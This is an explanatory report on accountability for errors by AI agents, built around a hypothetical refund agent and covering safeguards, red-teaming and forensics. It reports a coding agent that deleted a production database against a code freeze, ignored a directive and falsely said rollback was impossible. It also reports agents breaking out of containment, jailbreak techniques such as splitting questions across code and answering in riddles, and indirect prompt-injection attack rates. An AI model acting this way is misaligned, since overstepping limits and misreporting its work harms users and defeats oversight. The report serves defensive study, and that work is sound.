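# Safeguards, Red-Teaming and Forensic Investigation: Accountability for Errors in AI-Driven Automation

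## What the three tools are and what it means to answer for an automated error

Companies and public bodies increasingly let AI software decide and act with little human attention. Some of this software consists of AI agents, which carry out tasks by acting through other software, such as a database or a payment service, as well as producing text. When such a system makes an error, three tools help someone answer for it. A safeguard prevents an error, catches it, or limits its damage while the system runs. Adversarial tests are meant to find failures before they do harm. A forensic investigation reconstructs a past incident from preserved evidence, in a way that others can challenge. All three are needed now. In July 2026, for example, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

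A hypothetical online shop uses an AI agent to handle refunds. The agent reads customers' messages, looks up their orders and decides 10,000 refund requests a day. At two minutes per request, the same work would take about forty people a full working day. The shop has kept only a few staff, who see the cases the agent passes on to them and any later complaints. If the agent got one decision in a thousand wrong, it would still make ten errors a day. It runs on a language model that another company trained. Each run can leave a transcript, which records the agent's inputs, reasoning text, actions and results. The reasoning text, which the model writes before it answers or acts, is called the chain of thought.

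### Accountability

Mark Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability narrowly because, in debate about the European Union, the word had come to mean almost anything good in government. He defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, is obliged to explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a superior, a court, an audit office, a parliament or a journalist. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens calls a relation accountability only if it has all of these parts. Consequences must be possible, but they need not follow in every case. They can be as formal as a fine or as informal as bad publicity. The forum need not impose them itself, so an ombudsman who can only expose and recommend still counts if somebody else can act on the findings.

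The refund agent cannot be the actor under this definition, because Bovens's actors are people and organisations, and the agent cannot pay a fine or lose a licence. A forum can examine the conduct of those who gave the agent the power to pay, wrote its instructions, tested it or were supposed to be watching it. Saying "the system decided" describes the event but does not explain their conduct.

Under this definition, publishing a test report does not make a company accountable to outsiders if they cannot question it. Suppose the shop hires a tester, who makes 500 attempts to trick the agent and succeeds in four, and then publishes the tester's report on its website. Bovens regards such openness as an important precondition for accountability because forums need information, but transparency alone does not involve scrutiny by a specific forum. A customer who reads the report cannot ask why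 the tester chose those 500 attempts, or whether the agent still runs on the model that was tested. The shop does not have to answer, and it faces no consequences if its answer is poor. If a regulator could demand the transcripts, call in the tester and order the shop to switch the agent off, the same report would become part of an account. The report might already be part of an account inside the company, where the board can question the head of customer service and dismiss her. The shop's managers are then accountable to the board but not to the customers, so the claim that a company "is accountable" means little until someone names the forum.

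There will usually be several forums. Bovens distinguishes political, legal, administrative, professional and social ones, and warns that they ask for different information and judge by different criteria. A court would want to know whether the shop broke its contract with a customer, while an auditor would check whether the payments match the orders.

Forums have the reverse difficulty, which Bovens calls the problem of many hands: outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. At least four parties might answer for a wrong refund:

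- the model developer, which trained the language model and may since have changed it;
- the shop, which deployed the agent, wrote its instructions and connected it to the payment service;
- the tester, who chose what to try and what to leave out;
- the staff, who handled the exceptions and perhaps waved one through.

Bovens describes four ways a forum can assign responsibility. It can hold the organisation to account as a single body, which avoids having to search for individuals. It can start with the person at the top, who takes the blame externally and then calls subordinates to account internally. It can hold any member answerable for the whole organisation, which Bovens finds hard to reconcile with modern legal and moral intuitions except in small collegiate bodies. Or it can judge each person by his or her own contribution, which he considers the most morally adequate approach. He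 was writing about public organisations with a chain of command. Contracts rather than a chain of command connect the shop to the model developer or an outside tester, so starting at the top works only within each company.

Dividing the blame among four parties takes a great deal of evidence about causes, far more than holding the shop as a whole to account. The political scientist Olsen, quoted in *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability*, begins his description of accountability with "establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility", and for an automated error a forensic investigation does that work. Safeguards and tests come earlier. Accountability in Bovens's sense is retrospective, but he adds that actors who foresee a bad judgement adjust their conduct in advance. A shop that expects hard questions therefore has a reason to test its agent and keep the results.

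### Expected and unanticipated errors

An expected error is a kind of failure that someone identified before deployment, whether or not anyone knows how often it happens. An unanticipated error is a kind that nobody had identified before it occurred. Car engineers have a useful map of this distinction in ISO 21448, a road vehicle standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2022). An older series, ISO 26262, covers malfunctions, while ISO 21448 covers dangers that arise when nothing has broken but the design falls short, for instance because the software cannot correctly perceive the surroundings. ISO considers such causes especially relevant to machine learning. A refund agent that pays a fraudster because his letter was persuasive fails in much the same way, with every component in working order.

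ISO 21448 divides scenarios by whether they lead to hazardous behaviour and whether anyone knows of them beforehand. The 2022 edition uses the terms "hazardous" and "not hazardous". *Performance Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection on Trained Neural Networks* (Henriksson, Berger and colleagues, 2022) uses "unsafe" and "safe" when describing the 2019 edition.

| Region | In the refund example | Tool that acts on it |
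|---|---|---|
| 1. Known, safe | A customer returns an unworn coat in time and the agent pays | Ordinary tests confirm it |
| 2. Known, unsafe | A customer hides an instruction to the agent inside a message, a trick the shop has on its list | Safeguards shrink it |
| 3. Unknown, unsafe | The agent confuses day and month in some customers' dates and refuses refunds it owes | Red-teaming shrinks it before harm, forensic investigation after |
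| 4. Unknown, safe | A customer complains in verse, which nobody tried, and the agent copes | Wider testing moves cases into region 1 |

According to Henriksson and colleagues, identifying a hazard moves it from region 3 to region 2, and mitigating it moves it from region 2 to region 1. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022), a safety case for a braking system that detects pedestrians, likewise adds any unknown hazardous scenario found during validation to the known ones. Discovery alone therefore enlarges region 2. If a team finds thirty new ways to cheat the refund agent, the shop has a longer list of known dangers, but the agent remains as weak as before until someone builds safeguards. A forensic investigation also moves a hazard from region 3 to region 2, but only after the shop has suffered an incident. It can also show that a case everyone had placed in region 1 never belonged there.

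The regions measure the number of scenarios, and Reichenbächer, Hipp and Bringmann (2024), in *Statistical Modelling of Driving Scenarios in Road Traffic using Fleet Data*, stress that this is different from risk, which also depends on how probable each scenario is and how severe the harm. The difference matters for safeguards. A daily ceiling on the agent's total payments moves nothing out of region 3, since it reveals no unknown error. It does put a limit on what an unknown error of overpayment can cost. (It does nothing for the customers whose refunds the agent wrongly refuses.)

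How much remaining risk is acceptable? Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues (2025), in *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, work through an example from the standard's annexes, an emergency braking system that might brake for no reason and cause a rear-end collision. The benchmark is human driving. With *M* for the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and *A* for the number of rear-end collisions in that year, the average distance between collisions is

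*B* = *M* / *A*

and needless braking must not occur more often than once in that distance. The shop could copy the reasoning. If its staff used to decide a million requests a year and got 2,000 wrong, they made one error in 500 decisions, and an agent held to the same standard could make at most 20 a day.

The borrowed method has a weakness, however. The braking example uses a Poisson distribution to test whether the system meets its limit, and Betschinske and colleagues note that this distribution assumes events are independent. Errors by human staff may come close to that. But an agent that misreads a date format will misread it for every customer who writes dates that way. Twenty errors in a day may therefore come from a single flaw, and a month with few or no errors is weaker evidence that the system meets its limit than the formula implies.

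Region 3, which contains the unknown and unsafe scenarios, is harder to address. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) describes the explicit treatment of these scenarios as the original part of the approach. ISO 21448 requires developers to show with sufficient confidence that the risk from them is acceptable, and Betschinske and colleagues list real-world exploration and long-term fleet testing among the recommended methods. But according to *Is Scenario Generation Ready for SOTIF?* (2023), a review of the research literature, the standard offers 16 methods for evaluating the remaining risk but no method or metric for determining how many hazardous scenarios there are or how probable they are. This gap is one reason ISO added a clause in 2022 on monitoring vehicles after release.

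Applying the map to refunds also takes it beyond the standard's scope. ISO excludes cybersecurity threats and deliberate abuse from the standard. As an example of such abuse, ISO (2021), in a draft of the text, described a driver who attaches a substitute hand to fool the sensor that checks for hands on the wheel. For a refund agent, people who cheat on purpose are part of ordinary business. They also change the probabilities. Rain interferes with a camera by chance, but a fraudster who finds a weak spot in the agent will keep exploiting it until somebody stops him, and may tell others about it.

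Calling a gap "known" also requires saying when it was known and by whom. The 2021 draft notes that a gap in a specification can be known or unknown at a given point in a system's life. In the refund case, it can also be known to only one party. If the model developer had listed a weakness but never told the shop, the resulting error was expected, even if it surprised the shop, and a forum would want to know why the developer didn't pass on the warning.

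### Ordinary tests, adversarial evaluations and red teams

An ordinary test checks whether the agent does its job on typical input. The shop might run the agent on 2,000 past requests for which its staff agreed on the right decision, and count how often the agent decides differently. If those requests resemble the coming month's messages, the share of mismatches is a fair estimate of the agent's error rate with honest customers.

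An adversarial evaluation is also repeatable and scored, but the tester chooses inputs or conditions to make the system fail. The usual result is the attack success rate, the share of adversarial attempts that produce the failure in question. The four successes in 500 attempts give a rate of 0.8 per cent. The shop can use that rate to compare two versions of the agent under the same attack. It can't use the rate to predict what share of next month's refunds will be fraudulent, because real fraudsters will choose their own attacks.

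Red-teaming is an open-ended search for failures by people or AI systems who act as an adversary would. The shop might give three people customer accounts and a fortnight to get money out any way they can. They would work in a sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate the program under test from outside systems, so that no real payment leaves the bank. If they discover that the agent pays twice when a customer cancels an order halfway through the conversation, they have proved that the failure exists but learnt little about how often it happens. The shop can then add the failure to an adversarial evaluation as a fixed test and rerun it after each change. Fixed tests can only cover failures that somebody has already imagined, so they are mostly used to check region 2, while red teams explore region 3.

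The term "red team" comes from American military planning in the early 1960s. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran simulations for the United States armed forces in which a red team stood for the Soviet Union and a blue team for the United States. Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, also set a red and a blue team to argue over which contractor should build an experimental aircraft. Computer security later adopted the terms. A red team there tries to break into an organisation's networks on that organisation's orders, often without warning the blue team that defends them, and then reports how it got in. Developers of language models took up the practice from 2022, when research groups at DeepMind and Anthropic published studies in which people, or other language models, wrote prompts to try to draw harmful output from a model.

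### Forensic investigation of AI systems

"AI forensics" has two meanings. In much of the literature, it means using AI to assist digital forensics, for example when police software sorts the files on a seized computer or helps recover deleted ones. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) uses the term for the investigation of AI systems themselves. This second sense is the one that matters for the refund agent, because it covers finding out why the agent paid a suspect 40 times.

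Dehghantanha and Homayoun distinguish forensic investigation by three properties. It begins after an incident, unlike an audit before release or continuous monitoring. Its findings must withstand challenge in court, before a regulator or in a contractual dispute, so investigators have to document who held the evidence and show that nobody altered it, which an engineer who only wants to fix a bug doesn't need to do. Investigators also rarely have access to the whole system. Red-teaming shows how systems can fail, which helps investigators think of possible causes, but it doesn't establish which of them led to a particular incident.

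White-box access covers the model's internals and training, grey-box access covers only the records of its deployment, and black-box access covers only inputs and outputs. Dehghantanha and Homayoun illustrate these levels with an invented assistant at a financial advice firm that steers clients towards a fraudulent product and finally triggers an unauthorised transaction. The firm can compare logs and instructions and can attempt a replay, running the system again under the recorded conditions to see whether the failure recurs, but it cannot look inside the model. The model's provider can check whether poisoned training data caused the behaviour. An outside regulator sees the harmful outputs and has to infer the rest, with less confidence. They add that access is often less complete in practice than the labels suggest, and an investigator may have the logs but not the instructions that were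 in force.

Their three investigators correspond closely to the shop, the model developer and whichever authority takes up the customers' complaints in the refund case. The authority is the closest of the three to a forum in Bovens's sense, but it starts with the least evidence. It has to get anything beyond inputs and outputs from the companies it is judging, and Dehghantanha and Homayoun found no standard procedure for a model provider to hand over such evidence.

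## Listing the errors to expect and choosing safeguards against them

Before the agent handles a live request, the shop can list how refunds might go wrong and choose a safeguard against each error. Safety engineers have methods for making such a list, so that it depends less on who writes it. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), they start with the parts of a system and trace how a failure in each could lead to harm, while in system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with the harm and work back to what could cause it. The shop can try both methods on one error, in which the agent refunds a customer twice for the same returned coat.

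### Working up from the parts: FMEA

Sulaman, Beer and colleagues (2017), in *Comparison of the FMEA and STPA safety analysis methods*, describe FMEA in five steps. Analysts divide the system into components and write down what each is for. They list the ways each could fail, with a cause and an effect, then score the risk and choose countermeasures. In the shop, one component is the order record, which the agent checks to see whether a refund has already gone out. It fails if it shows a paid refund as unpaid. The cause might be that the payment service updates the record only after ten minutes, and the effect is a second payment if the customer writes again before then.

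The score is called the risk priority number. Analysts rate severity (*S*), probability of occurrence (*O*) and difficulty of detection (*D*) from 1 to 5 and multiply them:

*RPN* = *S* × *O* × *D*

The shop's team might score the late record 3, 2 and 4, which multiply to 24 out of a possible 125, and then deal with the errors that have the highest totals first.

A reversed detection scale can make the ranking wrong. *Towards Quality Management of Machine Learning Systems for Medical Applications* (2022) gives a failure a higher score the harder it is to detect, as the multiplication requires. Sulaman and colleagues print a scale that runs the other way, with 1 meaning that existing controls will very probably miss the cause. On that scale the team would enter 2 instead of 4 for the late record, and its priority number would fall to 12. Anyone who receives another team's FMEA should check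 which way the detection scale runs.

Multiplying the ratings also pushes rare but severe problems down the list. Sulaman and colleagues analysed a system that brakes a car before a collision. They gave an attacker posing as a measuring device the top severity, 5, but a probability of 1 and a detectability of 3, so the total was only 15, while frequent software restarts scored 60. A low probability rating would be hard to defend for refund fraud, because fraudsters repeat methods that work.

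For an AI agent, the table also needs rows for failures beyond those of individual components. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) sorts failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which the agent plans and acts, the agent's conduct (whether it stays within its authority), and the wider network of agents and people. A failure in the loop could also produce the double payment. If the agent sends the money, receives no confirmation in time and sends it again, a faster order record would not prevent the error.

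Sulaman and colleagues point out that FMEA considers only a single cause of an effect. The ten-minute delay is harmless unless a customer also writes twice during that time, and a table with one cause per row has no natural place for this combination.

### Working down from the harm: STPA

The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) sets out a method for analysing accidents that can happen without any part failing. One example is the Mars Polar Lander, whose leg sensors gave false signals when the legs unfolded. Engineers knew this would happen, but nobody had written it into the software's requirements. The software treated the signals as a landing and shut down the engines 40 metres above the surface.

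For the coat, an analyst would take these steps:

1. Name the losses and the hazard. The shop loses money, and the hazard is a state in which it has paid more than it owes on an order.
2. Draw the control structure, a diagram of who or what controls what. The agent controls the payment service through one action, "issue refund", and the order record gives it feedback. Staff who can issue refunds by hand belong in the diagram too.
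3. Go through the ways in which the action could be unsafe. The agent might fail to issue a refund that the shop owes, issue one that it doesn't owe, or issue one too early, too late or out of order. (Leveson and Thomas add actions that stop too soon or go on too long, which hardly applies to a single payment.) Paying for an order that the shop has already refunded is an unsafe action.
4. Work out how it could come about. The record may lag behind the payment, or a member of staff may have refunded the customer by telephone without telling the agent.

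The result is a requirement that the payment service reject a second refund on the same order unless a member of staff authorises it. This also covers an agent that retries after a missing confirmation, even if the analyst never thought of that case. Because the requirement constrains the dangerous action itself, the analyst doesn't need a complete list of its causes.

Rismani, Dobbe and Moon (2024), in *From Silos to Systems*, applied STPA to three AI systems: a linear model that warns of sepsis in premature babies, a learning algorithm that sets insulin doses, and tools that generate images from text. They found that the steps carried over, with adaptations for models that are opaque, act autonomously or produce complex outputs. They also found that the analysis produced a traceable chain from a harm to the people able to mitigate it, which would help a forum with the problem of many hands.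 However, the insulin system alone took eight months of monthly meetings between the lead author and two researchers.

STPA and FMEA each found hazards that the other missed when Sulaman and colleagues applied both to the braking system. FMEA found 21 hazards and STPA found 22. By their count, 13 were on both lists, eight were found only by FMEA and nine only by STPA. (Their table of matches gives eleven for STPA alone, because two of its broader hazards each cover two of FMEA's.) This was one system, and different analysts would probably have produced different lists. Leveson and Thomas, by contrast, report that in every comparison STPA found all the causal scenarios that older methods found, and many more. A shop with time for only one method could start with STPA, because the shop's worst errors are likely to involve several parts working as designed, and then check the components for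 anything STPA missed.

Both methods miss causes that nobody on the team imagines. Leveson and Thomas say that STPA can bring "unknown unknowns" to light early in development, and the double payment partly supports this, since an analyst can identify that error without having seen one. The STPA list would also include "fails to issue a refund that the shop owes", but it would show the agent confusing day and month as a cause only if somebody thought of dates. Both methods also miss actions that nobody has drawn. If the agent can run arbitrary commands on the shop's computers, "issue refund" is one of countless things it can do. Neither list gives a trustworthy error rate, because FMEA's probability scores are estimates and STPA has none. Both lists also go out of date as the system changes. Pan and colleagues want any change to a prompt, model, tool or workflow documented and the affected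 parts retested, but a shop can do this for model changes only if the developer announces them.

### Kinds of safeguard

The gaps in the lists matter when the shop chooses safeguards, because some safeguards work only against errors that somebody has described, while others work whatever the cause of the error.

| Kind of safeguard | In the refund shop | Must somebody have foreseen the error? | What gets past it |
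|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on permissions | The agent can pay only the card that bought the item | No | Wrong payments to the right card |
| Check on inputs or outputs | Software compares each payment with past refunds on the order | Usually | Errors of a kind the check does not cover |
| Human approval | Staff approve every refund above £200 | No | Errors that look right to a hurried reviewer |
| Spending or rate limit | Payments stop at a daily total | No | Small errors, and refusals of money owed |
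| Reversible action | The bank holds each payment for 24 hours | No | Errors that nobody notices within a day |
| Stop switch | Staff can cut the agent off from the payment service | No | Everything before somebody uses it |

Limiting an agent's permissions is usually the easiest place to start, since an agent that cannot change a customer's bank details cannot be tricked into changing them. Reversible actions and stop switches are of little use unless somebody notices the error, so they need a check or a complaint line alongside them.

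Spending limits protect less than they appear to, because they must be set above the normal total of legitimate payments. If the agent pays out £240,000 on a normal day and the shop sets the limit at £300,000, a sudden fault can cost £60,000 before payments stop, and honest customers then have to wait for their money. Ten wrong refunds of £30 each would not come close to the limit. Adding a limit for each customer account would give much better protection against a single fraudster, but hardly any more against a flaw that affects everyone.

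### A limit in software and a limit in words

The shop could put the £200 rule in the agent's instructions, as "Never pay more than £200 without asking a member of staff." Or it could program the payment service to reject any payment over £200 that lacks a staff member's approval code. The instruction influences what the agent tries to do, but the payment service would block an unapproved payment over £200 even if the agent tried to make it.

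An incident in July 2025 shows why the difference matters. Jason Lemkin was building software with a coding agent from Replit and had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. He then posted that the agent had deleted his entire database. In messages reported by SFist (2025), the agent wrote that it had disregarded a directive to "always show all proposed changes before implementing". Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent had deleted data from the production database, the one that live software uses, and said this "should never be possible".

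The agent could do this because it had access to that database. According to Fortune (2025), Replit's remedies included automatic separation of the development and production databases, better rollback tools, and a planning-only mode, but not more emphatic instructions. With the databases separate, an agent that ignores a freeze can still wreck the development copy, but it can't reach the customers' data.

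The agent had also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work. He recovered the data anyway and wrote, in a post that LatestLY reproduced, that the rollback had worked. The agent's claim could have led him to give up on a rollback that was available the whole time. The shop should therefore give its staff a way to check, without asking the agent, whether they can recall a payment. These accounts rest on posts by the two men and on the agent's messages, including its statement that it "panicked", which is also generated text. They are therefore much better evidence of the deletion and the recovery than of why the agent acted as it did.

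Replit's problem is common. Testers writing on Mondaq, a legal commentary site, say the weakness they find most often in agents is safety rules that exist only as instructions. Pan and colleagues recommend specifying an agent's job as carefully as a junior operator's, but restricting its authority like an untrusted account's, through checks that the agent cannot waive.

The agent still needs instructions because software cannot enforce every rule. A program can enforce "never refund more than the price of the order" because both amounts are in a database, but the shop has to leave "be generous when the delay was our fault" to the agent's judgement and to checks afterwards. Software limits can also have gaps. Pan and colleagues point to cyber evaluations in which agents got past their nominal containment and affected real systems, as in the Hugging Face intrusion.

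### Adding a second check

Suppose the shop has a check that misses 10 per cent of wrong refunds and buys another that also misses 10 per cent. If their misses are independent, 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 per cent, of wrong refunds get past both.

Now suppose that 6 per cent of wrong refunds share a feature that neither check can detect. Perhaps the customer sends a photographed receipt, and both checks rely on the same software to read it. Each check still misses 10 per cent overall. It misses those 6 per cent and another 4 per cent from among the remaining 94, so it misses about 4.3 per cent of the remainder. If those other misses are independent, the share that gets past both checks is

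6% + 94% × (4/94)² ≈ 6.2%

More generally, if each check misses a share *m* of errors, and a share *c* falls in a blind spot common to both, the share that gets past both checks is *c* + (*m* − *c*)² / (1 − *c*). Adding more checks with the same blind spot cannot bring this share below *c*. At ten wrong refunds a day, two independent checks would let through about 37 a year, and two with the shared blind spot about 225. A third check with that blind spot would cut the 225 to 219.

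Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem, because each catches 90 per cent of wrong refunds whether or not they miss the same ones. The shop has to run both checks on the same set of wrong refunds and count the ones that both miss.

Shared failures of this sort are a practical concern with AI. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so engineers could not simply multiply their reliabilities. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared checks that guard Anthropic's Claude models against misuse. Some were separate language models, and another was a probe, a small formula applied to the guarded model's internal activity as it writes. The scores of two of the language models correlated more closely with each other than one of them did with the probe. Combining that model with the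 probe stopped more attacks than combining the two language models, and took less computation.

The shop should therefore choose a second check that uses different information from the agent's. Asking another language model whether a refund looks reasonable exposes it to the same persuasive letter that misled the agent. A few lines of ordinary code can instead compare the payment with the bank's ledger, without using the letter at all.

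### The price of false alarms

A check also stops refunds that were right. Suppose 10 of the day's 10,000 refund decisions are wrong, and a check flags 90 per cent of the wrong ones and 2 per cent of the right ones:

- true flags: 10 × 0.90 = 9
- false flags: 9,990 × 0.02 ≈ 200

Staff receive about 209 flags, of which 9, or roughly one in 23, are wrong refunds. At three minutes per flag, they need nearly ten and a half hours to check them all, or about 70 minutes for every wrong refund they stop. The other 200 flags are false alarms. There are that many because the system makes 999 right decisions for every wrong one, and 2 per cent of the right ones are flagged.

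A second check can make this better or worse, depending on how the shop combines it with the first. The arithmetic of layers assumed that either check could hold a refund by itself. Used that way, two independent checks of this quality catch 99 per cent of wrong refunds but produce some 396 false flags a day, which take about 20 hours to review. If the shop instead sends a case to staff only when both checks flag it, they see about 12 cases a day, 8 of them wrong, and finish in under 40 minutes, but almost two of the day's ten wrong refunds get through. The saving will be smaller if the same unusual but honest orders trigger both checks. The better choice depends on what a missed error costs compared with an hour of staff time, which the shop knows but the builder of the check does not.

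Sorting alarms by severity also reduces the number that people must review. Boston, Hanson and colleagues (2026), in *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable*, did this for an AI system that carries out an auditing procedure. They processed 120 invented bundles of documents in 220 runs, with errors planted in some, and graded the monitors' findings using fixed rules derived from FMEA. Under these rules, 243 serious findings went to people and 10,210 lesser ones went to automatic tracking, which cut the number of cases analysts had to read by a factor of 43.

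The reduction is weak evidence that analysts would have read the right cases. Runs with planted errors looked the same as clean runs, because defects in how the system's parts fitted together masked the planted errors. Boston and colleagues conclude that a team should repair such defects before trying to detect individual errors, which is sensible advice for an unfinished system. Four of the five authors work for the company Reins AI, and the trial used no data from a system in real use.

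### Reviewers who defer to the machine

The calculation so far assumes that staff judge every flagged case correctly. But a reviewer who released every flagged refund without reading it would be right in 200 cases out of 209, and she would notice this within a few weeks. If reviewers release a third of the wrong refunds that reach them, the shop stops six of the ten wrong refunds a day instead of nine.

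Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to trust an automated decision despite contrary evidence. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people during a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, yet every participant followed it towards a blocked exit instead of taking a clearly marked safe route. Htin does not give the number of participants, and a fire puts people under more pressure than a refund does. The experiment shows that deference can be extreme, but it can't be used to estimate how often clerks would defer to an automated decision.

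People also pay less attention when a system nearly always works. Htin cites the 2021 crash of Sriwijaya Air Flight 182, in which the automatic throttle malfunctioned and the pilots, by his account, did not monitor the engine instruments for several minutes. He also cites the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged its safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family. Htin calls such a person a "liability sponge", who absorbs the blame for a task that people do badly. If the refund shop requires staff to approve 209 cases a day but gives them time for only 50, a forum that looks only at who signed the approval will blame the wrong person.

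In response, Htin proposes redesigning the review so that the person does some of the work before seeing the machine's answer. A judge, for example, would enter her own reasoning before a risk score appeared, and would then have to reconcile the two if they differed. He also wants systems to show when they are outside the range of their training data, and operators to practise handling failures as well as normal running. In the shop, a reviewer could read the order and the customer's message and decide before seeing the agent's decision.

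That seems likely to help, but it takes longer than clicking "approve", and Htin doesn't measure how many more errors reviewers catch this way. The shop won't know how well having a human approve every large refund works until it tests its staff, which it can do by slipping refunds it knows to be wrong into the queue and counting how many they stop.

### A safeguard with published measurements

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are among the few safeguards for language models that come with figures for both benefits and drawbacks. They check inputs and outputs to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give help it should refuse. Anthropic aimed them at universal jailbreaks, which work on the great majority of questions in a field. In this case, the field was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

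Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, wrote a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. They used a language model to generate examples of each kind, then used the examples to train one classifier to screen prompts and another to screen answers. The answer classifier scores each answer while the model is still writing it, so it can cut the answer off midway.

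Sharma and colleagues then invited 405 people to break a prototype, offering up to $15,000. In an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours, nobody got it to answer all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gave. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests to be practical for ordinary use. They then ran automated tests on a later version, which refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts held back from training, compared with 14 per cent without classifiers. This version increased refusals in real traffic by 0.38 percentage points and the computing needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent. The 3,000 hours and the 0.38 points therefore describe different systems, and quoting them together makes the safeguard look better than the tests showed.

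Further testing exposed weaknesses. Attackers split a forbidden question across pieces of harmless computer code and had the model reassemble it, or told the model to answer in riddles that looked harmless when read without the prompt. Cunningham and colleagues responded with a classifier that reads the prompt and the answer together. To save computing, they then put a lighter check in front of a heavier one, and finally used a probe as the lighter check. They count an attack as a high-risk flaw if it got the model to answer more than five of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

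| System | Attempts by testers | High-risk flaws | Flaws per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer (earlier design) | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 100 | 0.073% |
| One check on the whole exchange | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Cheap check, then a costlier one | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
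| Probe, then probe and classifier combined | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The saving in computing is large and hard to dispute, but the size of the fall in refusals depends on the baseline. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05 per cent with the 0.38 per cent of 2025. Their own rebuilt version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073 per cent, so the new architecture can't account for most of the drop.

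The gain in robustness is less certain than the table suggests, because testers found only one flaw in 198,000 attempts. At the earlier design's rate, they would have expected between three and four, and would have found one or none about 12 per cent of the time by luck. The testers' questions and rewards also changed between rounds. Bounty hunters found no universal jailbreak against either of the two-stage systems, but Cunningham and colleagues report that experts outside the bounty programme found some against the version without a probe, using automated tools and considerable effort. Anthropic built the safeguard and ran the comparison, and outside testers did much of the attacking.

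Cunningham and colleagues report that the final version guards Claude Sonnet 4.5, after a trial on a month of real traffic that ended on 1 January 2026. The probe reads that model's internal activity, so a new model requires a newly trained probe and new measurements.

A refusal rate of 0.05 per cent would mean five held refunds a day in the shop instead of 200, but the shop can't count on a rate that low. Instructions for making a nerve agent are recognisable from the conversation itself, while a wrong refund may read exactly like a right one and differ only in whether a coat arrived at the warehouse. The shop can still copy the order of the checks in Anthropic's trial, where the probe examined all the traffic and passed about 5.5 per cent of it to a classifier that needed more compute. The shop could first run a quick comparison of every refund with the warehouse's records, and keep the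 slower checks and the staff for cases where the records disagree.

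## Planning an adversarial test

The shop now has a list of expected errors and some safeguards against them, but nobody has tried to defeat those safeguards yet. Before anyone does, the shop has to decide what it wants to learn from the test, whom the testers should imitate, what they will attack, how much they may see, how long they have, and who can delay the launch if the results are bad.

### The question

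An adversarial evaluation would show the shop how often the tricks on its list work, while a red team would look for what the list leaves out. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) at Microsoft write in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* that red-teaming takes far more human effort than an evaluation. Microsoft's AI red team had carried out more than 80 operations by October 2024.

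Microsoft's team starts from the possible damage and works back to what could cause it, much as STPA does. The shop might start from "we pay for a coat that never came back". A team that starts from a catalogue of famous attacks may spend its fortnight on ones that can't harm the shop. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that some attacks work only on models capable enough to interpret them, so trying them on a small model wastes time.

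A badly chosen question is easy to spot in the finished report. For example, the testers might list twenty rude answers they got the agent to give, when the managers needed to know whether it would pay out money.

### The adversary

A threat model states whom the test imagines, what that person wants, and what he or she can see and do. The shop has at least four candidates:

- a careless customer, who quotes the wrong order number;
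- a fraudster, who writes to the agent to get money he isn't owed;
- an outsider who plants instructions in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a courier's note (an attack known as indirect prompt injection);
- nobody at all, when the agent merely meets odd conditions, such as an order record that lags behind the payment.

The test should include careless customers because honest people send most of the messages. Bullwinkel and colleagues include ordinary users among the people their red team imitates. They think harmful output is probably worse when it reaches someone who did nothing to provoke it, and they complain that most research assumes a hostile user. Fraudsters are rarer, but they repeat whatever works. Unusual conditions can also cause a loss without anyone intending harm, as the double refund showed.

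The case for including planted instructions rests partly on a public competition held by Gray Swan, a company that runs contests in attacking AI systems, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that between 8 March and 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to attack agents built on 22 models, in 44 scenarios with simulated tools. More than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Attacks through material that the agent read succeeded in 27.1 per cent of user sessions, compared with 5.7 per cent for attacks typed straight into the chat. The difference in danger to a shop may be smaller, because a real attacker must first get the text to a place where the agent will read it. If the refund agent never opens web pages, the testers can leave web pages out of the test.

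*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which reports on a follow-up competition in late 2025, gives a good example of a stated threat model. The attacker controls a fixed part of one outside source, sees the conversation up to that point, knows the exact action to bring about, and gets a single turn. To succeed, the attacker must cause that action and keep the agent's final answer from revealing what happened. Success rates ranged from 0.5 to 8.5 per cent across 13 models. Dziemian and colleagues treat these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks because, they say, real attackers usually know less. That is reasonable as long as real attackers are no more skilled or persistent than the contestants were.

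If testers describe their attackers only as "adversarial users", readers can't tell whether a low attack success rate reflects a strong agent or weak attackers.

### The system under test

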